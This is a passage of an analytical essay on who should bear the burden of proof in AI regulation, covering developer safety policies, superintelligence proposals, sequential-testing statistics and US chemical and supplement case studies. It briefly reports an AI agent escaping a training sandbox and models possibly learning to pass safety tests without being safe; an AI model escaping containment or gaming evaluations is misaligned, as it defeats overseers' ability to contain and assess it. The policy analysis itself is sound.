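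Williams and Freund still came to a more positive view. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to be honest about this than to retain a promise it would not keep. That is a reasonable defence of the company's candour, but in making it they concede the critics' main point, which is that Anthropic is now much freer to continue when nobody can show danger or safety.

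In return, Anthropic accepted a heavier burden of production. Its regular risk reports must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it concludes that risk across the industry is high and its case for continuing depends heavily on what rivals are doing, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic otherwise still judges its own case, although it says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for safety and whether their arguments are adequate.

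### Three proposals for the most powerful systems

Some people want every developer to bear the burden of proof, at least for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do this safely and controllably.

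The statement leaves the judgement to scientists and the public but does not name a body to decide when they have agreed. Consensus is a demanding standard, since a sizeable minority of scientists could keep the prohibition in place even if the evidence persuaded everyone else. A government that adopted this standard would have to decide whose opinion counted.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. When a law bans a kind of system outright, evidence that a particular system is safe doesn't help its developer. The dispute would be over whether the system was of the banned kind, and courts would presumably make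 the final decision. That dispute could be wide-ranging, since the magazine *Reason* objected that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Altman and Brockman did not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

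*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, calls the proposal a fancy way of having no limits. That is too harsh, because the duty to demonstrate safeguards would be an evidence-of-safety rule if an independent body enforced it. But the proposal names no judge and sets no first limit, so it can't yet stop anyone.

Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations, so a lower score is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

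Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures. But he objected that perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training and doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. He argued that a limit based on perplexity would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, and that it would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

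In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would not prevent. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result would hold for those models, particularly if a cap forced companies to put all their effort into other methods.

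A numerical limit would make it easy to tell whether a system had crossed it. But if perplexity is a poor guide to danger, a dangerous model could stay within the limit and a harmless one could cross it. Developers and regulators would still have to agree on the harder question of whether the safeguards were adequate.

### Whether the rule amounts to a ban

One objection to requiring evidence of safety is that the rule amounts to a ban if nobody can meet the burden of proof. Cotra's description of the science lends this objection some support. There are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on tests of such behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Because it is unclear whether AI research will suddenly speed itself up, researchers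 struggle to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. In these conditions, no developer could show that the probability of losing control was below 1 in 100,000.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes full safety cases as an aspiration. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

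Supporters of the rule can reply that it would not block most models, since developers can still argue that weak ones are unable to cause the harm in question. Anthropic did so for Claude Sonnet 4. Developers could also still release a more capable model by arguing that the risk is contained. Claude Opus 4 went on sale under something close to an evidence-of-safety rule. These examples show that developers can meet the burden for biological weapons, although Anthropic was judging its own evidence and an independent regulator might have been stricter.

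Supporters should concede that, for loss of control, the rule might amount to a ban for some time. If nobody can show that a system will stay under human control, they consider that a good reason not to build it yet. Opponents then need to argue that the benefits justify a risk nobody can put a confident limit on, or that a halt would make the danger worse, not just that the proof is difficult. A regulator could lower the standard, as the Supreme Court did in *Addington*, but it would have to accept that more of the dangerous systems would get through.

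Anthropic's chief executive takes the opposing side in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the benefits of AI are great. He believes it is possible to build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. On this view, the company continues until it is persuaded of the danger, which is close to an evidence-of-danger rule with the developer as judge.

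Amodei does want to slow down. His outline for legislation includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law could require developers to provide substantial evidence without making them halt whenever it was inconclusive.

### Building a system to find out whether it is safe

Another objection is that some evidence of safety can come only from testing a model after it has been trained, so a rule that required complete evidence before training would prevent anyone from starting.

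A developer can get around this by proving its case one step at a time. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model needed a new comprehensive assessment once its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, had grown fourfold since the last one. A company that wanted to increase effective compute 64-fold would therefore go through three such steps. A model also needed a new assessment after six months of improvements in other methods. OpenAI's September guidelines apply a similar idea within training and call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

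Dividing the work like this helps only if one model is a good guide to the next, which would not be true if ability jumped suddenly between two checks. Training itself can also be dangerous. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to keep it isolated. A developer therefore needs evidence that its containment will hold before it starts gathering evidence about the model.

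### Weak safety cases

Lenient reviewers can greatly weaken a rule that requires evidence of safety. Suppose 20% of the systems developers submit are dangerous, and reviewers approve 90% of the safe systems and 30% of the dangerous ones. About 7.7% of the approved systems will then be dangerous. People may trust these systems too much because each has officially been found safe.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider a "risk case" alongside each safety case, in which someone argues that the system is dangerous. If this exposed half of the bad safety arguments that reviewers would otherwise have accepted, without blocking any good ones, the share of dangerous systems among those approved would fall from 7.7% to 4%. Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep investigating after approval, and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the safety case.

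These checks work only if the auditors are competent and independent. Cotra warns that talk of verifying safety cases is premature, because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to confirm or refute. She would rather have outsiders investigate the most important questions themselves and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Scientists could then check the conclusions and see which evaluators were too friendly to the companies they examined.

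METR tried to work this way when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in August 2026. It published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader of METR's report can judge what the evidence means about as well as she can.

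## How the rule affects the length of a dispute

A dispute over a danger threshold ends when the evidence is strong enough for one side to win, when somebody stops paying for more evidence, or when a new model makes the question obsolete. How strong the evidence must be depends on the standard of evidence. The burden of proof determines which side benefits while the dispute is unresolved, and therefore how many trials anyone runs and how quickly.

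### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how long it takes to reach a given standard of proof. His *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) set out a way to choose between two hypotheses without fixing the number of trials in advance. After each trial, the tester updates the odds and compares them with an upper and a lower bound. The tester concludes that the system is dangerous if the odds reach the upper bound, concludes that it is safe if they reach the lower one, and otherwise runs another trial.

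Suppose that each trial gives one novice a laboratory task and a model to help with it, and that 10% of novices succeed with a safe model and 20% with a dangerous one. The tester starts with even odds and wants to be 95% sure, so the odds of danger must rise to 19 to 1 or fall to 1 to 19. A success doubles the odds of danger, because it is twice as likely with a dangerous model. A failure multiplies them by 8/9, because 80% of novices fail with a dangerous model and 90% with a safe one. Five successes in a row would be enough to show danger, but showing safety would take 25 failures in a row.

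The table gives the average length of the test at five trials a week.

| True success rate | To be 95% sure | To be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (safe) | 72 trials, 14 weeks | 123 trials, 25 weeks |
| 14.5% (in between) | 106 trials, 21 weeks | 259 trials, 52 weeks |
| 20% (dangerous) | 60 trials, 12 weeks | 101 trials, 20 weeks |

The test takes longest when the success rate is 14.5%. At that rate, there are about 5.9 failures for every success, just enough to cancel its effect on the odds. The odds rise and fall until a chance run of successes or failures brings them to one of the bounds.

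These figures are easiest to check in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), because each trial then adds or subtracts a fixed amount. A success adds 0.693 and a failure subtracts 0.118. The bounds are 2.94 away from the start for 95% and 4.60 away for 99%. With a dangerous model, the average step is 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118, or 0.0444. The test ends at the correct bound 95% of the time and at the wrong one 5% of the time, so on average it ends 0.9 × 2.94, or 2.65, above the start. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0444 gives about 60 trials. (The true averages are somewhat higher, because the last trial usually carries the odds a little past the bound.)

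This method doesn't work at 14.5%, where the average step is zero. *Some Improvements in Setting Limits for the Expected Number of Observations* (Wald) derives new limits for average steps near zero because the earlier ones were too far apart to be of much practical use. When the average step is zero, the length of the test depends on how much the steps vary. The typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of trials, so a bound twice as far away takes four times as long to reach. The average length is the squared distance to the bound divided by the variance of a single step, which is 0.0816 here. That gives 2.94² / 0.0816, or about 106 trials, for bounds at a distance of 2.94, and 4.60² / 0.0816, or about 259, for bounds at 4.60.

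Near the threshold, the length of a dispute grows with the square of the required log-odds. Raising the standard from 95% to 99% makes the test about 1.7 times as long for a dangerous model and nearly 2.5 times as long for one in between. A standard of 99.9% would take about 155 trials (31 weeks) for the dangerous model and 584 (more than two years) for the one in between. At 14.5%, about one dispute in nine would last more than twice the average, which means over 42 weeks at the 95% standard and about two years at 99%.

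Better statistical methods would not shorten these disputes much. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average than Wald's method when one of the two hypotheses is true. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis*, Wald's method needs about half as many observations as the best fixed-size test when the error rates are 3% or less. This advantage can disappear when a model's true rate lies between the two hypotheses, a case the proof does not cover. At the 99.9% standard, Wald's method can then take 584 trials on average, compared with about 480 for a fixed-size test.

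The result is also less informative when a model's true success rate lies between the two hypotheses. At a rate of 14.5%, the test ends in a finding of danger about half the time and a finding of safety the other half. The tester would be 95% sure either way, although neither hypothesis was true.

A dispute takes fewer trials to settle if the policy sets the danger threshold further above the baseline success rate. If the policy defined a dangerous model as one that triples the success rate to 30%, identifying such a model at the 95% standard would take about 17 trials on average, by the same calculation. Even a model at the new point of balance, a success rate of 18.6%, would take only about 31 on average. But a model that doubled the success rate to 20% would be close to that point, so its result would be little better than chance.

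### Why the pace matters more than the standard

Moving the burden of proof does not change the bounds. If either side needs 95% confidence to win, a dispute over a model with a 14.5% success rate takes 106 trials on average to settle, whichever side has the burden. At five trials a week, that is about 21 weeks, during which the developer continues under an evidence-of-danger rule and waits under an evidence-of-safety rule.

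But the side content with the interim default has little reason to hurry. At one trial a week, the same 106 trials would take two years. Meeting a standard raised to 99% would take one year if the tester still ran five trials a week. A reluctant tester can therefore lengthen a dispute more than a much stricter standard would.

That reluctance can be hard to see, because a company that questions a trial's design may be trying to improve it or may welcome another month's delay. Economists have studied the same incentives in drug approval, where companies run the trials and regulators read the results.

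### When the developer has to prove safety

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) divides Wald's problem between two parties. One pays for the research and wants approval, like a drug company or an AI developer. The other judges the results, like a regulator. The developer can stop researching at any time, which amounts to accepting rejection.

In the model, a product is either good or bad, and both parties start with the same estimate of how likely it is to be good. Everyone sees the research results as they arrive. The developer gains a fixed amount from approval, even if the product is bad, while the regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Rejection is worth nothing to either party. The decision is final, and both would rather have a benefit sooner than later.

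In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a developer that may ask for approval only once does just enough research to make the regulator indifferent between approving and rejecting, then applies. If the regulator can instead send the developer away to do more research, it demands stronger evidence, because it benefits from the research without paying for it. The developer then has to pay for more research to win approval, so it gives up sooner when early results are bad.

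In the third arrangement, the regulator commits to a standard in advance. It chooses a more lenient standard than it would insist on case by case, because the developer is more willing to continue through disappointing results when the target is reachable. Both parties do better than when the regulator can keep asking for more. Henry and Ottaviani compare this arrangement to American drug regulation after 1962, when Congress strengthened the Food and Drug Administration's control over trials.

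In the earlier illustration, suppose the developer must bring the probability of danger down to 5% but stops paying for trials if it rises to 80%. With a success rate of 14.5%, the dispute lasts 50 trials on average instead of 106, mainly because the developer abandons the model about two-thirds of the time. The developer would also abandon 24% of safe models, compared with 5% if it continued until it had shown danger or safety to the 95% standard.

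If the regulator requires the probability of danger to fall to 1% and the developer responds by giving up at 70%, the average dispute at 14.5% lasts 48 trials, almost the same as before, but the developer abandons 43% of safe models. A stricter standard can therefore lead developers to abandon safe models without making disputes any longer, so the speed at which the regulator closes its cases would not reveal the harm.

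These giving-up points are only examples. A company that expects to earn billions from an AI system would continue much longer than a university laboratory with a small grant, even if both had the same evidence. In the version of the model that includes prices, a higher price also makes the developer more persistent, so the regulator may want to set a stricter standard to discourage wasteful trials. The risk that a developer gives up on a safe system too early is probably greatest for small developers and for systems that would benefit the public but earn little.

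Under an evidence-of-safety rule, prolonging doubt benefits those who want an AI model withheld. A rival keeps its customers for longer if a competing model is stuck in review. A regulator may also expect more blame for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a safe one. Each loses little by asking for another trial. The regulator in the formal model does lose something by delaying a good product, so it eventually stops asking for evidence, but a rival has no such reason to stop.

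The assumptions leave out some features of AI disputes. Reviewers often start with different estimates, and companies don't publish every result as it arrives. A developer would also suffer if its model caused a catastrophe, although Henry and Ottaviani say their analysis can be extended to cover liability and damage to a company's reputation. Few of these assumptions are needed for the central point, which is that someone who can demand research without paying for it will tend to demand more than someone who pays.

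### When the developer may continue in the meantime

Under an evidence-of-danger rule, the developer benefits from delay. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model a firm that earns money from a product until withdrawing it. People continue to learn about the product after its release, perhaps at a different rate. The firm earns the same amount whether the product is good or bad, while society gains from a good one and loses from a bad one. Without regulation, the firm would do no research, release the product at once and never withdraw it.

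Suppose a disputed model earns $10 million a week and the developer controls the pace of the trials. Slowing from five trials a week to one would lengthen the average dispute at 14.5% by about 85 weeks, during which the model would earn about $850 million. Refusing to run any trials might provoke the regulator, so a slow programme with many pauses could be safer for the company.

*Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) models how a firm might do this. In the model, a regulator decides when to take an irreversible step, such as recalling a drug. News about the product arrives from outside, and the firm can add evidence by choosing which tests to run, if any, and when. The firm can delay the recall even though it must disclose whatever its tests find.

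If the firm strongly prefers to keep selling, it runs no tests while the regulator is content to wait. When a recall becomes imminent, the firm runs a partly informative test. A bad result leads to the recall, while a good one reassures the regulator just enough to wait a little longer, and the firm runs no more tests until a recall is imminent again. Orlov and colleagues call this "pipetting" information. The regulator receives a series of genuine results but on average does no better than if it had received none.

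The outcome is better when the two sides mostly agree about which products should stay on the market. The firm can then credibly promise to reveal everything later, and the regulator gains by waiting. A firm that strongly disagrees with the regulator can make such a promise credible by handing the trial to an outside contractor. In the model, these outsourced trials are more informative than the firm's own but come considerably later. An AI company that announced a large independent study might therefore be both offering better evidence and delaying a decision.

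A firm that wants the regulator to act sooner may instead reveal everything immediately, because the regulator expects more evidence and will wait until it arrives. A developer seeking approval under an evidence-of-safety rule is in roughly this position, while one trying to avoid a halt under an evidence-of-danger rule is like the firm resisting a recall. Changing the burden of proof can therefore change how quickly the same company reveals what it could learn.

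There is little direct evidence for this result about incentives. Orlov and colleagues call their evidence from drug recalls anecdotal. Their model also focuses on the timing of tests, while in Henry and Ottaviani's model the developer gives up because research is expensive. An AI developer seeking approval could quickly disclose the evidence it had and still refuse to pay for a long trial.

Liability would make waiting less attractive to a firm that is allowed to continue. Henry and colleagues consider a charge for each period in which a harmful product stays on the market. As bad news accumulates, the firm expects to pay more and eventually withdraws the product voluntarily. Without liability, the firm prefers to stay on the market until regulators order a withdrawal. But the charge also makes research less attractive. Henry and colleagues conclude that liability is best for products that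 bring little benefit to anyone but the firm, and that regulators should waive it when the benefits to others are large enough.

That reasoning is harder to apply to a catastrophe. A company may not have enough money to pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a court may not be able to trace the pandemic to a particular model. If the company expects to pay for only a small part of the harm, it still gains from waiting.

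### When a new model arrives first

The calculations so far assume that each trial adds to the evidence from earlier ones. But AI developers replace their models quickly. METR's Luca Righetti notes that a company typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks. The Active Site trial ran for eight weeks and took much longer to prepare.

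Suppose a new model arrives every 12 weeks, and the tester runs five trials a week and has to start again with each model. If each model has a success rate of 14.5%, nearly two-thirds of disputes will still be open at the 95% standard when the next model arrives, and more than nine in ten will be at the 99% standard. These disputes lapse undecided because people move to the new model before anyone can settle them.

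Old evidence is rarely worthless, since one model is often a fair guide to the next, but partial carry-over may still not be enough to reach the 95% bound. Suppose that every model in a series is dangerous, that the log-odds halve with each replacement, and that the developer runs one trial a week. The twelve trials between replacements add about 0.53 to the log-odds on average. The log-odds level off at an average of about 1.07 just before each new model, which is a probability of danger of 74%. Chance could still raise the probability to 95%, but running the programme for longer would not raise the average. At five trials a week, the average would pass the 95% bound.

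When a dispute lapses, the side that benefits from the interim default wins. Under an evidence-of-danger rule, a developer can release a slightly changed model and argue that the old results no longer apply. Under an evidence-of-safety rule, a new model can make the developer's own evidence out of date, and the developer may have to pay for new trials before each release. That gives it a reason to release new models less often, or to argue that the new model is much like the old one. A company might therefore make opposite arguments about the same two models, depending on who has the burden of proof. Competition probably affects release dates more than the incentives under either rule do.

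Righetti suggests that where people constantly need evidence, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants and observing their performance as new models appear. This would save the months of preparation before each study. It would also show whether results from one model predict results from the next, which testers must know to decide how much old evidence to keep. Collecting enough results on any one model would still take time.

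### When the developer judges its own case

In the examples so far, everyone has counted successes honestly and stopped at the agreed bounds. A developer that judges its own model has reasons to do otherwise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes "distortive pressures" on Anthropic's risk assessment under its previous policy. That policy required Anthropic to halt after declaring a crossing, even if no other developer did, which he thought would have been extremely damaging to the company and would have done the public little visible good.

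Karnofsky felt pressure to conclude either that capabilities were below the danger threshold or that the company's safeguards were on track to be strong enough. Either conclusion would have avoided the halt, so more reliable capability tests would have removed only part of the pressure.

Even a small bias can have a large effect near a threshold. If the developer dismisses one in four of the dangerous model's successes, the recorded success rate falls from 20% to 15%, close to the point where successes and failures cancel out. Each dismissal could look reasonable on its own, perhaps because the participant seemed unusually skilled or the sample might have been contaminated. But together they lengthen the average dispute at the 95% standard from 60 trials to about 103, or from 12 weeks to 21, and the test finds danger only about 57% of the time instead of 95%.

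If a developer may continue until it declares its own model dangerous, it can prolong a dispute by leaving the question open. If it must declare the model safe before continuing, it is tempted to settle the question too soon. Anthropic's previous policy was closer to the second rule, and Karnofsky describes pressure under it to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. A developer's quick decision under that kind of rule is therefore weak evidence that the case was easy.

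Karnofsky had a motive to stress these problems, but his account deserves some weight because he was describing a weakness in his own employer's judgement and his description fits the company's incentives.

Anthropic tried to reduce the pressure by changing the purpose of its assessments. The new risk reports are supposed to describe the current level of risk instead of showing that the company has met a standard. Karnofsky expects honesty to be easier when a particular conclusion no longer brings a penalty he considers unreasonable. He is probably right, but a finding of danger also now does less to stop the company.

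An outside judge would have less to lose from a finding of danger, though suitable judges are hard to find. Karnofsky wants reviewers with no financial or other connection to Anthropic that could create a conflict of interest, but many of the company's employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review it. He also worries that the company would have little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer, because it would be hard to argue publicly about confidential details.

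### A long dispute and a long exposure

The harm from a long dispute depends on the interim default, which is whether the model stays in use or is withheld until the dispute ends. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. If it is, leaving it in use causes 10 units of expected harm a week. If it is safe, withholding it loses 1 unit of benefit a week. The expected loss is then 3 units a week if the model stays in use and 0.7 if it is withheld. At a success rate of 14.5%, raising the standard of proof from 95% to 99% adds about 31 weeks to a dispute. Over those weeks, the expected loss is 93 units if the model stays in use, but only about 22 if the developer withholds it.

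If a dangerous model did only 1 unit of harm a week, continuing would do 0.3 units of damage and withholding would still do 0.7. The longer dispute would then do more damage under an evidence-of-safety rule. So it makes little sense to judge a rule by how quickly it settles disputes without also considering what happens to the system in the meantime.

A short dispute can also leave people exposed to a risk for a long time. A nonprofit that has to prove a model dangerous might run out of money after five weeks and drop its case, and people might then go on using the model for another year. Conversely, a developer and a regulator could argue for a year about a model that nobody is using. The risk would stay low, although patients or businesses might go without something useful.

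An unresolved question can be fairly harmless if the developer keeps extra safeguards on while the doubt lasts, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The remaining risk then depended on how well those safeguards worked. Some of the burden of the delay fell on users whose legitimate questions the safeguards blocked.

Righetti proposes regular trials and would accept a somewhat higher risk in the few months between them, provided that misuse is unlikely and the company can reverse the release. He would not accept this if the possible harm before the next trial was intolerable, or if that trial was too far away. With downloadable weights, the risk continues after the dispute ends, even if everyone agrees that the model is dangerous.

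The interim default can also change how fast evidence arrives. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities, such as company mergers, whose wider effects become clearer only once they are under way, when undoing them is costly. Under an evidence-of-danger rule, a model in use might similarly produce evidence that no laboratory trial would, which could end the dispute sooner. But if the model is dangerous, producing evidence this way harms the public.

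How useful this evidence is depends on the threat. A model that helps people break into computers might leave traces in security reports within weeks, and a company that uses AI in its own research can measure its progress every month. But few people would try to make a biological weapon, and those who did would hide it. A year without an attack would therefore be weak evidence about whether the model could help with one, and leaving it in use would prolong the exposure but do little to settle the dispute sooner.

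## Decision times under each rule for chemicals, supplements and a shuttle launch

Formal models show the direction of the incentives but not how long real disputes last, so this section takes some dates from three American cases. In 2016, Congress shifted the burden of proof for new industrial chemicals, so the same agency has reviewed the same kind of product under both rules. Since 1994, the government has had to prove that a dietary supplement is dangerous, while a drug maker has to prove that its product is safe. In January 1986, the burden shifted from one side to the other during a conference call on the night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart.

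### New chemicals before and after 2016

A company that wants to make a new chemical in the US has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under the Toxic Substances Control Act. *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains how the law changed on 22 June 2016. Before then, the company could start production 90 days after sending its notice unless EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. Now it can't start until EPA has made a finding about the risk, so the chemical stays off the market if EPA does nothing.

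EPA used to make formal findings on only about 20% of new chemicals, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. It dropped the other 80% from review, and companies could sell them. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, gives two reasons in *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff, Ph.D* (2026). Sometimes EPA's staff took a quick look and felt confident that a chemical was safe, and sometimes the 90-day review period ran out before they knew enough to act. The second group of chemicals fell in the grey zone, and the old rule let companies sell them.

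A lack of information now counts against the company. EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016) explains that if the agency can't make a reasoned evaluation, it must issue an order, which usually restricts how companies may make or use the chemical.

The same document allows a rough comparison of the two rules. EPA had 334 notices under review when the law changed, and it restarted its review of 135 of them under the new rule. By 19 September, 89 days after the law changed, it had cleared 22, or about one in six. It had provisionally decided that another 84 might present an unreasonable risk or that it knew too little about them. EPA would have objected to some of those 84 under the old rule too, but it had not marked any of the 135 for restriction or closer study before the change.

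EPA's published figures for the years before 2016 do not include review times, but the average wait can be roughly estimated by dividing the number of notices in the queue by the number that arrive each year, if the queue is fairly stable. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* lists 628 notices for fiscal year 2015. With 334 in the queue, the estimated average wait was a little over six months. On 1 April 2025, EPA had 427 notices under review and had received 192 in the previous fiscal year, for an estimated average wait of about 27 months, roughly four times as long.

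Reviews of contested chemicals were already slow under the old rule. Of the 334 notices in the queue in June 2016, 199 were on suspended clocks because the companies had agreed to give EPA more time to negotiate restrictions, wait for tests or look more closely. Most chemicals used to leave review within about three months, while a disputed minority stayed much longer. The new law sent far more chemicals down the slow route, rather than lengthening every review from 90 days to two years.

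GAO measured how long EPA took on the reviews it completed each year. EPA must make the same kind of finding on new microbes, such as genetically modified bacteria for industrial use, within the same 90 days.

| Year of completion | Chemicals: within 90 days | Chemicals: more than 180 days | Microbes: within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 53% | 93% |
| 2018 | 3% | 89% | 73% |
| 2019 | 14% | 69% | 75% |
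| 2020 | 8% | 70% | 92% |
| 2021 | 6% | 71% | 97% |
| 2022 (to 16 May) | 0% | 90% | 65% |

(The figure for the second half of 2016 was 66% within 90 days, but GAO counted only from the day the law changed, so no review could yet have taken long.) EPA officials deny missing these deadlines, because in almost every case the company had agreed to pause the review period. Companies have little choice but to agree, since they can't sell a chemical without a finding.

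The most recent count is in *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), by the American Chemistry Council, an industry group. It reports that EPA had 453 new chemicals under review on 28 May 2026, 416 of them for more than 90 days and 307 for more than a year.

The microbe reviews suggest that an evidence-of-safety rule is not always slow. EPA finished most of them on time, and between June 2016 and May 2022 it cleared 158 of 159 microbes without restrictions. EPA reviews far fewer microbes than chemicals, and through a separate process, so the comparison is loose. Still, it fits the view that the burden of proof causes long delays mainly where the evidence is unclear.

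### Staff, scope and certainty

EPA blames the delays mainly on a lack of money and people. Its budget for this work stayed roughly level for six years after the law changed. In fiscal year 2022, the responsible office had 305 full-time staff and estimated that it needed 374. In June of that year, the division for new chemicals had two human health assessors, whose work is essential to every review. Freedhoff told the Senate in March 2026 that four administrations had struggled with the backlog and that a shortage of resources was a main reason. By then, the staff who administer the law had fallen by about 40 from roughly 360 at the end of the Biden administration.

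Engler (2026) disagrees in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, given at the same hearing for a coalition of chemical companies. He argues that a lack of resources doesn't explain the delays, because the number of findings changed little after EPA's budget rose in fiscal year 2023. But his table shows 101 findings in 2023, 144 in 2024 and 89 in 2025. New assessors need time to learn the work, and many experienced staff left in 2025, so these numbers fit Freedhoff's explanation at least as well as his.

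EPA's claim that its work increased about fivefold is also too simple. EPA bases it on having to make a finding on every notice instead of one in five, but companies now submit fewer notices. A fifth of the 628 notices in fiscal year 2015 is about 126 findings, while the 192 notices in fiscal year 2024 need 192 findings, an increase of about 50%. Each finding now takes more work, and EPA has a backlog to clear, but a shortage of staff can't easily explain the whole change.

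Congress also required EPA to consider uses that are "reasonably foreseen" as well as those the company intends. In September 2016, EPA was planning to restrict 199 chemicals from the old queue, and for 43 of them its only concern was a foreseen use. Part of the slowdown therefore comes from having to review more uses, and would have occurred even if Congress had not changed the burden of proof.

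Engler's stronger argument is about how much certainty EPA demands. He describes a biodegradable laundry ingredient whose only hazard was to aquatic life. By EPA's own worst-case models, the ingredient would exceed the level of concern at its known processing site only if the site used seven times the annual production. EPA restricted it anyway, because someone could exceed that level in the future. According to Engler, EPA restricts any chemical with more than a low hazard, no matter how much testing the company has done, so companies have concluded that testing isn't worth the money. His account is one-sided, but if he is right, an evidence-of-safety rule can discourage research when no realistic amount of evidence would satisfy it.

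Companies cause some of the delay. GAO reports that EPA often has to redo its assessments because companies submit information late, which can add months. In April 2025, EPA was waiting for the company to supply information or sign an order on 136 of the 427 open notices. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, mostly blames the companies for the delay.

Better management can also speed up decisions without a new law. EPA (2025) announced that it had raised the number of risk assessments for chemicals made in small quantities from 15 a month to 53. These chemicals get a shorter review, and the improvement did not carry over to the main queue. EPA completed fewer reviews in total in fiscal year 2025 than in 2024, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, where Engler works. The firm found it promising that EPA took less than six months on average to review 18 chemicals submitted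 in fiscal year 2025. But that average covers only chemicals that EPA received and decided in the same year, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

The effect of understaffing a regulator depends on where the burden of proof lies. When the EPA ran out of time under the old rule, people were exposed to chemicals that nobody had properly assessed, whereas under the present rule companies wait. A government that wanted AI developers to prove safety before release would need to hire the reviewers first, or the backlog could halt releases even though no legislator had voted to halt them.

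Long waits may also lead companies to submit fewer notices. The number fell from 628 in fiscal year 2015 to 413 in 2018 and 202 in 2019. Engler says many companies now launch their products in other countries instead. Fees are another possible reason, since the largest drop came in the fiscal year when EPA's new fee rule took effect. In either case, the review times leave out chemicals that companies never submitted.

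The comparison with AI fails most clearly on speed. A molecule does not change during 27 months in a queue, so its test results are still valid. In the same period, an AI developer that produced a new model every 12 weeks would have produced nearly ten.

Delaying a new chemical can prolong a risk, because some of the older chemicals that stay in use are more hazardous than their proposed replacements. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) found that 16 of the 19 manufacturers interviewed had experienced delays, and six said the process gave older chemicals an advantage over new ones. An AI model that stays in use while its successor waits is usually less capable, so waiting is more likely to reduce the risk when the danger threshold is based on capability. There are also far fewer frontier models than new chemicals, so a regulator could assign many more people to each one.

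### Ten years to ban ephedra

Ephedra is a plant that contains ephedrine and related stimulants, which raise blood pressure and heart rate. In the 1990s, American companies sold it in pills for weight loss and athletic performance. To sell the pills as a new drug, the companies would have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the pills were safe and effective. But under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act, which became law on 25 October 1994, they could sell them as a supplement without approval. To remove a supplement from sale, the government had to show that it presented a significant or unreasonable risk, and the Act gave the government the burden of proof on every element of the case.

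By 1994, the FDA was already receiving reports of injuries. The table shows how long the rest took.

| Date | Event | Time since the 1994 Act |
|---|---|---|
| June 1997 | The FDA proposes limits on dose and length of use | 2 years 7 months |
| April 2000 | The FDA withdraws most of the proposal | 5 years 5 months |
| February 2004 | The FDA publishes a ban, effective in April | 9 years 3 months |
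| April 2005 | A federal court in Utah rules against the ban for low doses | 10 years 5 months |
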